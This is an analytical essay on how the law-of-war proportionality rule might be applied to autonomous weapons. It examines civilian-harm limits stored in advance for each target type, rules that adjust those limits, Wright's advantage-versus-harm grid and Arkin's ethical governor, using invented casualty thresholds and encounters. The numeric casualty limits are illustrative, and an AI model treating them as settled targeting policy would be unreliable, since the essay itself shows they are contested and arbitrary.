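# Fixed criteria for military advantage in autonomous weapons, and the problem that the advantage changes

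## What military advantage means in the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, allows armed forces to attack military targets even when they expect to kill or injure civilians nearby. But the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm (deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects) is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Commanders make this comparison before they attack, usually with a particular target in mind.

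Autonomous weapons make the comparison harder, because the person who switches one on does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. Some lawyers and ethicists propose that people make the comparison in advance and store the result in the weapon as a civilian-harm limit, the highest expected civilian harm at which the weapon may still strike a given target. The main objection is that the military advantage of destroying a target changes as the war goes on, so a limit that was reasonable when it was set may no longer be reasonable when the weapon strikes.

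No treaty yet covers autonomous weapons as a class. On 21 November 2026 the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The states instead gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Meanwhile the general rules of the law of war apply, and the relevant ones are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

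### Autonomous weapons, activation and target profiles

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person activates it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and many critics of these weapons all use some version of this definition.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how autonomous weapons work. Sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed, weight or radio signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, a stored pattern such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The close-in guns that most navies have had for decades to shoot down incoming missiles count as autonomous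 weapons. So do some loitering munitions, which fly over an area until their sensors pick up a matching target, and, in a crude way, mines that explode under the weight of a vehicle. A drone that steers itself to a target a person has already picked does not count as an autonomous weapon.

Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The ICRC sees armed forces relaxing these limits, with a wider range of targets and more offensive use.

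Whoever activates such a weapon does not choose which object will trigger it, or when and where, so it is unclear when the "attack" begins. The protocol defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves the timing open, and lawyers disagree about it. The ICRC dates the attack from activation, because no human can make assessments for the weapon after that point. In its view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active.

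### Two places where advantage enters the law

Military advantage first appears in the definition of a lawful target. Under Article 52(2) of the protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Its destruction, capture or neutralisation must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

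Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, meaning that they are military in themselves, wherever they are. Their contribution to the enemy's war effort is fairly stable. Other objects become targets only for a time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. A hotel housing troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross is also only a temporary target. Attacking an object is unlawful if destroying it does not yet offer a definite advantage, or no longer does, even if no civilians are nearby.

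Advantage comes in again once the target has qualified. Article 51(5)(b) classes an attack as indiscriminate, and therefore illegal, if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 turns this into duties for the people involved:

- those who plan or decide upon an attack must refrain from launching it if they expect excessive harm;
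- they must cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive;
- where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that puts civilians in least danger.

An attack on a lawful target can still fail the proportionality test. In the Galić case of 2003, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the shelling of a football tournament in Dobrinja, a suburb of Sarajevo. A significant number of soldiers were there, and soldiers are lawful targets. But the crowd numbered about 200, including many children, and the majority held that anyone shelling it would clearly have expected civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage.

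The proportionality rule is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the protocol, and it applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes breaking the rule a war crime in international conflicts, but only if the attacker knows that the harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall advantage.

### What counts as concrete, direct and military

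The treaties don't define any of these words. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of about 20 experts in Quebec, collects the ways armies, courts and scholars have interpreted them.

There is a fair amount of agreement on what "concrete and direct" means. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol takes the phrase to mean a substantial and relatively close advantage, which excludes gains that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. The British military manual of 2004 requires an identifiable and quantifiable advantage that flows directly from the attack, and rules out any "pious hope" of a better situation later. The commentary also treats this as a stricter test than the "definite" advantage of Article 52(2). An object can therefore qualify as a target because of a gain that is too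 remote to justify much civilian harm.

What makes an advantage "military" is more contested. The 1987 commentary counts only gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. Harvard's manual on air and missile warfare counts anything that directly helps the attacker's operations or hinders the enemy's. The US Department of Defense's manual adds the security of the attacking force and the diversion of enemy resources and attention. Most authorities exclude purely political, economic or psychological gains, such as wearing down civilian morale, and one account also excludes forcing the enemy to negotiate. States also disagree about whether to measure the gain from a single strike or from the larger attack it belongs to.

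The chance of success matters as well. Prosecutors in the Gotovina case, also before the Yugoslavia tribunal, argued that the target's value should be considered relative to the likelihood of destroying or neutralising it. A valuable target justifies less harm if the weapon will probably miss it than if a hit is nearly certain.

Anyone who wants to program a civilian-harm limit into a weapon first has to decide what counts as military advantage. Killing a tank crew counts on every reading. A strike that mainly draws enemy forces away from elsewhere counts under the American manual but hardly fits the 1987 commentary, so the limit for the same target could differ considerably depending on which one the programmer followed.

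### The reasonable commander

The treaty refers to harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause and to advantage "anticipated". Both terms concern what the attacker could foresee when deciding. If a commander bombs a headquarters on good intelligence but the staff left an hour earlier, the lack of any gain does not by itself make the attack unlawful. A commander who expects to kill forty civilians for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if, by luck, all forty are away that day. Under a test based on results, the first commander would be blamed for bad luck and the second excused for recklessness. Nobody could apply such a test before the attack, when it could still save lives.

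Gisel records that twelve states, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, made declarations to this effect when they joined the protocol. The idea is called the Rendulic Rule and comes from the Hostages Case, a war crimes trial held after the Second World War. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that the law therefore holds people to different standards depending on what information they have access to. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear things that a pilot overhead cannot.

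The usual test of a commander's judgment is what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available, though there is some dispute about how far this test extends. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein holds that the advantage depends on the attacking commander's own state of mind, since the value of a gain depends on the plan it serves. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, accepts the point about plans in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, but argues that, ethically at least, the estimate must still be reasonable. Commanders sometimes cling to a useless position or overvalue the destruction of outdated equipment, and such mistakes should not excuse civilian deaths. This seems right, because if the attacker's own valuation were final, an attacker could justify almost any harm to civilians by valuing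 the target highly enough.

The forward-looking test still requires a commander to keep paying attention after deciding to attack. The ICRC reads the law as requiring timely information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues, the ICRC says instructions issued in advance are not enough by themselves. A stored limit is such an instruction, so on this reading it is not enough by itself either.

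### Three steps in one judgement

So far the weighing has looked like a single act. Zając, following the lawyer Daniele Amoroso, divides it into three:

1. estimating the civilian harm that the strike would cause;
2. assessing the military advantage that it would bring;
3. deciding whether the harm is excessive compared with the advantage.

Different people can do different steps. A general who cannot calculate a bomb's blast can still rely on an analyst's figure when deciding whether to drop the bomb.

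The military calls the first step collateral damage estimation. It predicts the incidental harm from using a particular weapon against a particular target at a given place and time. For example, it might predict whether a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on a bridge would collapse the apartment block beside it. Armed forces have built their methods for this into software, though they often classify the details. Zając calls what the software does "physics, not ethics", and notes that even sceptics of autonomous weapons accept that a machine could do the basic version.

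The physics can predict what happens to a building, but not how many people are inside, which depends on the hour and on where the target is when the weapon finds it. People may also die later. If the strike on the bridge damages a power station, for example, some may die because they cannot call an ambulance during the blackout. Zając thinks that planners must count those deaths, and that they could load a database of essential infrastructure into the weapon, since power stations and hospitals rarely move. Such a database would help the weapon avoid the power station, but it would be less useful for predicting how many people a blackout would kill in a given week, which depends on things like fuel for hospital generators.

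Assessing the advantage is harder because it has no unit of measurement. The British manual's word "quantifiable" implies one, but no one has supplied it. Planners can often estimate how many people a strike will kill, but rarely how many it will save. Zając lists the reasons a soldier might give for destroying a tank: it was about to kill me; we win if we destroy more of theirs than they destroy of ours; it cost several million dollars and my missile cost eighty thousand. These are sensible measures of survival, attrition and money respectively, but there is no way to convert one into another. Ground gained is no easier to measure, because its value depends on what an army can do with it.

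Even if the military advantage could be measured perfectly, someone would still have to weigh it against civilian deaths. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor called this a comparison of "unlike quantities and values", and an Israeli military manual states that there is no set formula. The comparison is easiest when there are lives on both sides. Zając discusses an American captain, under fire with two wounded men, who fired missiles into a building that he knew held a mother and her child. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would give soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives roughly equal weight, which would make the captain's decision defensible if the two men would otherwise have died, but not if the building had held two mothers and four children. Few decisions in war are that simple, and Hurka himself says that the comparison cannot be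 precise.

The lawyer J.D. Wright proposed grading both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, then using a three-by-three grid to decide whether the harm is excessive. Extreme cases are easy, since substantial harm for a marginal advantage is plainly excessive. But finer categories do not remove the problem, because commanders would argue about what counts as moderate instead of what counts as excessive.

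A wide grey area remains, and views differ on who should benefit from it. On the permissive reading, close cases are not violations. The legal philosopher Adil Haque argues for the opposite presumption, that soldiers should hold fire unless the attack is clearly proportionate. A human commander can decide cases in the grey area without saying where its edges are, but whoever sets a civilian-harm limit has to choose a specific number.

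After making this split, Zając treats the problem as one for people, arguing that programmers and commanders make the decisions, not autonomous weapons. A weapon could in principle estimate the civilian harm just before it strikes and check the estimate against a stored limit. But to set that limit, people would have had to judge the military advantage, and how much harm would be excessive in relation to it, before activating the weapon. The question is whether they can do that for a target they have not seen and a strike whose time they do not know.

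## Setting a civilian-harm limit in advance for each type of target

In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons, arguing among other things that nobody could program a robot to apply the proportionality rule. Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, replied in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that people could do much of the work beforehand. They suggested giving the weapon "a base maximum collateral damage level of X for a tank", after a person had decided that X generally satisfies the rule. Other types of target would have their own maximums.

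### The rule and its inputs

For the weapon, this comes down to one comparison:

*Strike a target of type t only if H ≤ L(t).*

*H* is the expected civilian harm from this particular strike, and *L(t)* is the civilian-harm limit for that type of target. The comparison comes after the weapon has identified a lawful target, and it needs three inputs:

- The target type comes from the weapon's sensors and target profiles.
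- The expected civilian harm comes from collateral damage software, just before the strike. Staff officers have to load the maps and population data first.
- The limit comes from people, before activation, and already contains their judgement of both advantage and excessiveness.

The weapon therefore never estimates military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher leave that to humans, who remain fully responsible for it. An operator who sends an imprecise weapon into a city, where excessive harm is reasonably likely, breaks the law whatever limit the weapon stores. Human forces already divide the work similarly. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the commander who authorises an attack is responsible for the proportionality analysis, not the soldier who carries it out.

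Setting X requires a few decisions, including which harms to count. The law covers injuries and damage to civilian objects as well as deaths. Zając thinks that anyone who claimed to know exactly how to weigh these against each other would seem insane, for instance by saying that seven families may lose their homes to save one life but eight may not. He suggests upper bounds on "various kinds" of damage, which would mean that the weapon stores several limits and holds fire if a strike would exceed any of them.

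The programmer also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. A strike that will certainly kill one person and a strike with a one-in-twenty chance of killing twenty people both have an average toll of one. A limit on the average toll would allow both strikes or neither, while a limit on the worst plausible toll might allow the first and forbid the second.

### Very conservative, or adjustable

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that military advantage depends on context, so they require the limit to be either very conservative or adjustable to the circumstances.

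Their example of a conservative limit is one civilian for an enemy tank, which they think would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. In a quieter phase of the war, destroying a tank might not justify any civilian deaths. The commander would then "simply decide not to employ" a weapon whose limit cannot be adjusted.

With a limit set in advance, the commander has to make a difficult judgement at launch. Someone else may have chosen the limit, perhaps years earlier and with a different war in mind. The commander has to know what it is and decide whether it suits every tank the weapon might find while it is active. If it doesn't, the only remedy is not to launch the weapon.

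Staff could set an adjustable limit to suit the situation before each launch, or change it by radio while the weapon is searching. Schmitt and Thurnher also expected later weapons to adjust their own limits using preset variables. But if a commander sets the limit an hour before launch and then loses contact with the weapon, the limit is as fixed from activation onwards as one the manufacturer built in.

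### A limit for one identified target

Zając defends limits set in advance for two kinds of attack. The easier case is a strike on one target that people have already identified, such as a rail link. Senior commanders judge how much civilian harm its destruction would justify, and the weapon compares its own estimate of the harm with that limit when it arrives.

Zając argues that human pilots already work this way. Senior officers know what a target is worth to the wider plan, while the people who carry out the strike often don't. So pilots are not expected to halt an attack on their own initiative unless the civilian harm would be extreme. He thinks that if a pilot may act on a superior's judgement, replacing the pilot with a machine makes no moral difference.

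He gives each judgement an "expiry date", which depends on the target. A rail link that matters to enemy supplies will probably matter just as much tomorrow, but a civilian building that anchors the enemy's defences may stop doing so within an hour. Pilots usually strike within hours of receiving their orders, perhaps within a day, and he would limit autonomous weapons to a similar period.

The comparison with a pilot works better for changes in civilian harm than for changes in military advantage. If a crowd gathers beside the building, the weapon's estimate of civilian harm rises above the limit and it holds fire. But if the defenders leave, the advantage drops while the estimate of harm stays the same or falls, so the weapon still strikes. A pilot who noticed the empty trenches could at least ask for new orders.

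### Price tags in a war of attrition

Zając's harder case is the target of opportunity, where a commander sends a weapon to look for tanks, artillery or air-defence vehicles in one sector without knowing which ones it will find. For this case he proposes giving each class of target a "price tag", the number of civilian lives that people judge worth risking to destroy a typical member of the class.

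Zając confines price tags to strikes on military hardware in conventional wars of attrition, where each side tries to wear down the other's forces. In such a war, losing a tank nearly always hurts the enemy, wherever the tank is, so part of its value is the same for every tank of that type. Soldiers on the ground already think this way, because they rarely know how one tank fits into the larger battle. An army also makes tens of thousands of these decisions in a war, and they are similar enough for a common policy. Zając compares them to taking pieces in chess, as opposed to winning the game. He wants commanders to judge targets of strategic or political value case by case instead.

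Commanders and their staffs, with help from lawyers and ethicists, would set the civilian-harm limits for a given sector of the front and revise them every few days. The weapon would operate only in that sector and for a limited time. If communications are good, Zając prefers a stricter arrangement in which the weapon holds fire or refers the decision to a human commander whenever the expected civilian harm is more than negligible. The preset limits are for when jamming or the pace of the fighting rules this out.

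The limit for each type of target reflects only what the lawyer William Boothby calls generic military advantage, the gain from destroying any object of that type. Destroying a tank that blocks the main road of a coming offensive brings a much larger advantage than destroying a typical tank, but the weapon cannot recognise this, so Zając counts the extra advantage as zero. The weapon would then underestimate the advantage of destroying most of its targets and hold fire in cases where a human crew would shoot. Zając accepts this as a military disadvantage and thinks humanitarians should welcome it.

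Even the generic advantage can disappear, for example when an enemy force is about to surrender, or when a tank has broken down or been abandoned by its crew. A weapon may well fail to recognise that a tank is in this condition. Destroying the tank still stops the enemy from recovering it, but the attacker's own side might otherwise have captured it. Zając asks commanders to consider how often their weapons would make this mistake before using them.

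### Three target types and four encounters

Suppose a staff limits expected civilian deaths to one for a tank, four for an air-defence launcher and zero for a supply truck. These figures and the four encounters below are invented.

| Encounter | Limit | Expected civilian deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tank in a farmyard, firing on friendly infantry | 1 | 2 | Hold fire |
| A broken-down tank in a village street, its crew gone | 1 | 0.8 | Strike |
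| An air-defence launcher beside a block of flats | 4 | 3 | Strike |
| A supply truck at a crossroads | 0 | 0.1 | Hold fire |

One of the two tanks is killing soldiers. If stopping it would save a squad of nine, many commanders would accept two civilian deaths, but the weapon holds fire because the expected deaths exceed its limit of one. The other tank threatens nobody, and destroying it would hardly justify a civilian death, but the weapon strikes because the expected 0.8 deaths are below the limit. The staff may still have been right that one civilian death is a reasonable limit for tanks in general.

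When the weapon wrongly spares the first tank, the attacker's own soldiers suffer the harm, but when it wrongly strikes the second, civilians may die for almost no military advantage, which the proportionality rule exists to prevent.

The launcher case depends entirely on whether four was a sensible limit, which the weapon cannot check. The truck's limit of zero raises a more practical difficulty, because it forbids any strike with even a small chance of killing a civilian. In an inhabited area, that rules out nearly every strike. A staff that wants a near-zero limit still has to decide how small a risk to ignore.

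### The case for deciding beforehand

The law gives the people who set a limit some discretion. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment" and treats proportionality as a matter of common sense and good faith. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that a limit has to be reasonable, not exact. If sensible officers would set the figure for a tank anywhere between one and three, any figure in that range is acceptable.

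The lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck has written that it is impossible to state that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając accepts this for a precise number such as 241, but he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive, and that killing one usually is not. He argues that if nobody could say even that much, commanders and judges could not apply the proportionality rule.

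This reply works for low limits, because people agree about them. But the staff has to store one number, and the reply doesn't help them choose between a limit of five and a limit of twenty.

Another lawyer, Marcus Wagner, objects that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar will be worth at a particular moment. Zając answers that this depends on how far in advance, since artillery shells and torpedoes also arrive some time after they are fired, and militaries still manage to judge those attacks. The comparison is fair for short delays, but it doesn't extend to a weapon that searches a sector for hours, because a shell lands within minutes at a place that somebody chose.

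Setting the limit in advance also gives military staff time to debate it and lawyers time to review it. Zając compares price tags to the rules for emergency triage and the formulas that set priorities for COVID vaccines, which specialists drafted so that the outcome would not depend on one local doctor's intuition. After a bad strike, investigators can look up the limit and ask who approved it, which is harder to do with a decision that an officer made in seconds under pressure. The comparison with triage is imperfect, however, because somebody examines each patient before applying the rule, while a price tag is applied to a tank that nobody has looked at.

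Zając argues that a pilot ordered not to exceed a certain civilian toll often has to estimate the toll as well. The pilot knows roughly what the strike is for and wants it to go ahead, so may lower the estimate, perhaps without realising it. Software has no such wish, so it would not lower the estimate for that reason. The argument is plausible, though Zając gives no evidence of how often pilots do this.

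Even without a pilot, the people who set the limit can still be biased. Zając himself cites Adil Haque's observation that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of their preferred moves. A commander who does this will set the limit too high. That error will affect every strike by every weapon that uses the limit, whereas a pilot's biased estimate affects only one strike.

### Averaging over unlike cases

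A single limit for a type of target covers objects whose destruction would bring very different military advantages. Suppose a weapon is likely to encounter ten tanks. Eight are in working order, and destroying each would justify up to two civilian deaths. The other two are wrecks, and destroying them would justify none. A limit set at the average of 1.6 deaths per tank would allow too much harm for the wrecks and too little for the working tanks.

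Whether such averaging is lawful depends on what the attacker could have known. If neither the weapon nor anyone else could tell a wreck from a working tank, each tank offers an eight-in-ten chance of a gain, and it seems reasonable to lower the limit to match. But if a heat sensor or a reconnaissance drone could tell them apart, the average ignores information that the attacker could have had. Schmitt and Thurnher stress that attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, including using outside sensors when these would measurably improve identification. A preset limit is easier to defend when the tanks it covers differ only in ways that nobody could feasibly detect.

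Some critics would reject even that. The ICRC holds that proportionality requires context-specific human judgement, which people cannot delegate to machines. Amoroso warns that assigning a numerical value to each set of targets would trivialise the assessment by making it merely quantitative. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, also describes the judgement as complex and contextual, and argues for adjusting the law to regulate these weapons better.

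Defenders of the coded rule can answer that people made the judgement and the weapon only applies it. That answer is convincing for the rail link, where commanders judged the actual target. It is weaker for harm limits set by target type, because there people judged a typical tank.

Amoroso also objects that a bare number leaves out differences between the civilians at risk. He would give more weight to the lives of children, for example. Zając rejects this because he fears that once armies rank civilian lives, they will start to see the lower-ranked groups as targets. Amoroso's related worry about indirect harm seems easier to handle, since a weapon with a database of essential infrastructure could block any strike that would damage that infrastructure.

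Schmitt and Thurnher answer such complaints more generally by arguing that the law should not hold machines to a higher standard than people. Soldiers misjudge targets too, and the law requires them only to be reasonable. But soldiers make different mistakes from one another and can learn from them, while copies of a weapon with the same badly chosen limit will all make the same mistake until somebody notices and changes the limit.

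### A ceiling treated as an allowance

Attackers must take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, even when the harm would not be excessive. A limit of four therefore does not by itself entitle them to kill four civilians. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attacker trying to cut off an electricity supply may not hit the substations if cutting the transmission lines is feasible, would achieve the same military result and would endanger fewer civilians.

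They apply the same reasoning to the choice of weapon. Using an autonomous weapon would be illegal, even if the expected civilian harm were well under the limit, if a human-controlled weapon would cause less harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk.

The basic comparison does not check whether the harm could be reduced. Suppose that waiting ten minutes for a bus to leave would cut the expected toll of striking the launcher beside the flats from three to one. The weapon would still strike at once, because three is already below the limit of four. A better program would first search the available times, angles and munitions for the least harmful way of destroying the launcher, then compare that option's expected toll with the limit.

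Zając expects autonomous weapons to be good at such precautions. They have no crew to protect, so they could wait to be fired on before shooting, or be sacrificed to spare civilians. He adds that armies would have to test this for each design, since a small missile running out of fuel, for example, has few options left.

Officers who know that a strike is allowed to kill up to four civilians may stop looking for a way to kill none. If enemy commanders learn that a tank won't be attacked where the strike is expected to kill more than one civilian, they have a reason to park their tanks among civilians. Keeping the limit secret would make it harder to exploit, but would also prevent outside critics from examining it, and openness to inspection was one of the main arguments for having a limit.

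### Harm summed over many strikes

The limit applies to each strike separately. If it allows one expected civilian death per tank, a group of weapons could destroy forty tanks, with up to forty expected civilian deaths, without breaking the rule.

This matters because harm and advantage often don't add up in the same way. If they did, the greater harm from attacking forty tanks instead of one would be matched by the greater advantage of destroying them. In *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the Dutch military lawyer van den Boogaard (2016) imagines a swarm of armed drones attacking moving targets in a city. The harm from each strike is proportionate, but together the strikes start fires that cut off every escape route. He also points out that once one weapon has achieved the operation's aim, the remaining strikes are worth less, so the total advantage may be less than the sum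 of what each strike would be worth alone. He concludes that someone has to assess the harm for the operation as a whole, and that a human commander must be involved.

How much civilian harm to add together depends on what counts as one attack. The Asser Institute (2024) gives an example based on the work of its researcher Jonathan Kwik. A commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. Three hours later, the commander sends it against four more tanks, which are guarding the main routes of a city, and it fires six shots. There are thirteen attacks if each shot counts as one, or eight if each target does. Kwik's method gives five, presumably because the platoon counts as one attack and the tanks on the separate routes count as four.

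*The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (Kwik, 2024) proposes treating strikes that are close together in time and space as a single attack. It rejects treating every shot as an attack, which would rule out autonomous weapons altogether, and treating every activation as one, which would permit very extensive autonomous action. Under this proposal, a commander who sends a weapon against a platoon of four tanks would weigh the expected harm from all four strikes together, so a limit for each tank would not be enough.

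Even a sensible grouping doesn't account for the total civilian harm of the war. Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, observe that every attack may be proportionate while the total number of civilian deaths becomes intolerable. They propose a further test, applied throughout the war, that would weigh the overall harm against the war's strategic aims. They offer this as a direction for the law, not a settled rule. The gap affects human forces just as much. The University of Oxford is taking part in a £1.5 million project on the gap, which it calls a legal "blind spot".

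A coded limit could help here, because before any launch the staff can multiply it by the expected number of strikes to get the highest total of civilian deaths it would permit. The staff could also store a cap on the total, so that the weapons stop once the expected deaths from all their strikes reach ten, for example. But several weapons could share such a cap only by communicating to keep a common count, and limits are usually stored in advance because communications may fail.

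## Rules that adjust the limit to circumstances

In the invented example above, a fixed limit of one civilian per tank led the weapon to spare the tank that was firing on infantry and strike the one that had broken down. A rule that took gunfire and cold engines into account might have handled both better. Several lawyers and engineers have proposed rules of this sort. People still write the rules beforehand, but the limit depends on what the weapon detects.

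### A base limit with adjustments

The advantage of destroying the same type of target can vary widely. Schmitt and Thurnher compare two attacks on the same command post, each likely to kill five civilians. An attack early in the war brings more advantage than one made when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Likewise, destroying a tank far from the front brings less advantage than destroying one that is attacking friendly troops.

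They give two examples of how a weapon might adjust its own limit. It could accept more civilian harm when it finds a concentration of tanks, because each tank in a group is more dangerous than it would be alone. It could also adjust the limit depending on whether a tank is heading towards or away from the front.

Schmitt and Thurnher suggest no figures, but the simplest version would be a sum:

*L = B(t) + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …*

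*B(t)* is the base limit for that type of target. Each *x* is one if the weapon detects a particular circumstance and zero if it doesn't, and each *a* is the number of expected civilian deaths that the circumstance adds to the limit or subtracts from it. Suppose a staff sets a base of one for a tank, adds one if the tank is in a group of four or more, adds one if it is heading towards the front, and subtracts one if it is heading away.

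| Tank | Adjustments | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, parked | none | 1 |
| Alone, heading away from the front | −1 | 0 |
| Alone, heading towards the front | +1 | 2 |
| One of six, heading towards the front | +1, +1 | 3 |
| One of six, heading away from the front | +1, −1 | 1 |

The limit for the advancing column depends on how the staff combine the circumstances. If they doubled the base for each circumstance instead of adding one, the limit would be four, and a strike with 3.5 expected deaths would go ahead. There is no legal reason to prefer either method. The staff may also have added the bonus for groups because tanks usually gather before an attack, in which case they have counted the same danger twice.

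The bonus for groups raises another problem once an attack begins. Six tanks parked far apart would justify up to six expected deaths in total. If they are parked together, the limit is two for each of the first three strikes. The three tanks left are too few to count as a group, so the limit drops to one per strike. The total is nine, or twelve if the weapon counts the tanks only once, at the start. Zając quotes a proposal by the legal scholar Maziar Homayounnejad that would address this by programming the advantage to change with the number of targets already destroyed.

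Every new adjustment makes the rule harder to review. With ten yes-or-no circumstances, the staff chooses a base limit and ten adjustments, but those eleven numbers set the limit for 1,024 combinations of circumstances. Nobody is likely to discuss most of them. This weakens one of the better arguments for setting limits in advance, that lawyers and officers would have time to examine them.

The adjustments also rely on signs that only roughly indicate a tank's military value. A tank driving away from the front may be retreating, or it may be fetching ammunition and due back within the hour. A tank with a cold engine may be a wreck, or it may be waiting in ambush. An enemy could also park three inflatable decoys beside a real tank, which would raise the number of civilian deaths the rules allow for destroying it.

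A more cautious staff could allow only adjustments that lower the limit. Mistakes about direction or engine heat would then make the weapon spare tanks it should have struck, but they would never raise the permitted civilian harm above the base limit. However, the weapon would still hold fire on the tank in the farmyard, the case that first made adjustments attractive to soldiers.

### Grids of advantage against harm

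A person could also grade the military advantage and look up how much civilian harm it justifies, instead of adding up adjustments. Wright drew up a three-by-three grid for this in *'Excessive' ambiguity* (2012), intended for human commanders and their legal advisers, not for machines. The rows are for marginal, moderate and substantial military advantage, and the columns are for the same three grades of expected civilian harm. The commander assigns both grades in good faith, and the grid gives the answer a reasonable commander should reach.

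An attack counts as proportionate if its harm and its advantage have the same grade. If the harm is one grade above the advantage, the attack is excessive, and if it is two grades above, the attack is clearly excessive and may be a war crime. Wright puts a question mark in the cell where both are substantial, because authorities disagree about whether any advantage can justify extensive civilian losses. In a counterinsurgency, where an army needs the population's trust, he advises commanders to hold fire when the grades are equal.

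In a footnote, Wright offers sample figures for the harm: up to one civilian casualty is marginal, two to four is moderate, and five or more is substantial. With these figures, a programmer could turn the grid into a short list of limits:

| Military advantage | Most casualties allowed, conventional war | Most casualties allowed, counterinsurgency |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | No strike |
| Moderate | 4 | 1 |
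| Substantial | 4, with 5 or more in dispute | 4 |

A coded grid is much like the limits in the previous section, except that it sets a limit for each grade of advantage instead of each type of target. The weapon could estimate the casualties to find the column, but a person would have to supply the grade, which determines the row. If the person assigns the grade before launch, it can go out of date just as a fixed limit can.

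Wright's example shows how much the verdict depends on the grades. Thirty-five enemy soldiers with a tank and four light armoured vehicles are blocking a city bridge next to a block of flats. Planners expect an air strike to kill or seriously wound between four and nine residents. By the sample figures, four casualties are moderate and nine are substantial. If clearing the bridge is a moderate advantage, the strike is proportionate at four casualties and excessive at nine. If the advantage is substantial, the strike is still proportionate at four but falls in the disputed cell at nine. The top grade has no upper limit, so ninety casualties count the same as nine.

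The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a finer grid, five by four, in 2009, but he is better known for designing software to enforce such rules. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, which he wrote with Ulam and Duncan, describes a component that checks each lethal action the weapon is about to take against a stored set of ethical constraints. If the action would break one, the component blocks it, alerts the planning software so that it can look for another option, and warns the operator. This is a sensible way to enforce constraints, but somebody still has to write them, including any that depend on how much a target matters.

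Zając thinks Wright's grid improves on the guidance in the law itself, but he objects that Wright's and Arkin's grids only move the vagueness into their labels. Wright's sample figures address half of this objection because they specify the grades of harm, but Wright gives no figures for advantage, which he says will always vary with the circumstances. A commander who wants a strike to go ahead can therefore call the advantage substantial, and the grid provides no way to check whether it is.

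### Bentham's arithmetic

A more ambitious plan would have the program calculate the advantage by adding up its parts. Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018), starts from the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that an act is right if it causes more pleasure than pain. Bentham's method was to list the pleasures and pains for everyone affected, add up each side and compare the totals. Winter argues that the proportionality rule already has this form, with military gain in place of pleasure and civilian harm in place of pain. Officials, officers and programmers could therefore turn Bentham's method into algorithms, and the weapon would apply their judgements without needing to understand them.

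They would first have to decide which harms and gains to list. Winter would include everything by default. The harms could include toxic smoke from burning buildings or the psychological effects of seeing the aftermath, even though these are hard to forecast. The gains could include pressure on the enemy to negotiate, which some lawyers exclude. A claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia counted such pressure when it found an Ethiopian attack on a power station proportionate, partly because Ethiopia meant the attack to push Eritrea towards a ceasefire.

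They would also have to decide how far the gain extends. The gain from destroying a tank might be the friendly lives and property the tank would otherwise have destroyed, or the success of the whole operation, such as the capture of a base. Winter prefers the broader view, provided that planners take an equally broad view of harm and include long-term damage to civilians' health. This treats gain and harm alike, but it is hard to apply in a weapon that judges one strike at a time. If capturing the base takes ten strikes and the program credits each with the whole gain, it counts that gain ten times.

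The hardest step is expressing military advantage and civilian harm in the same units. Bentham measured a pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people it reached, among other things. A program can easily represent certainty as a probability and the number of people as a casualty estimate. But intensity describes a feeling, so it can't measure the value of capturing a crossroads. The program would need to know how many lives the crossroads is worth, and nobody has been able to supply that number.

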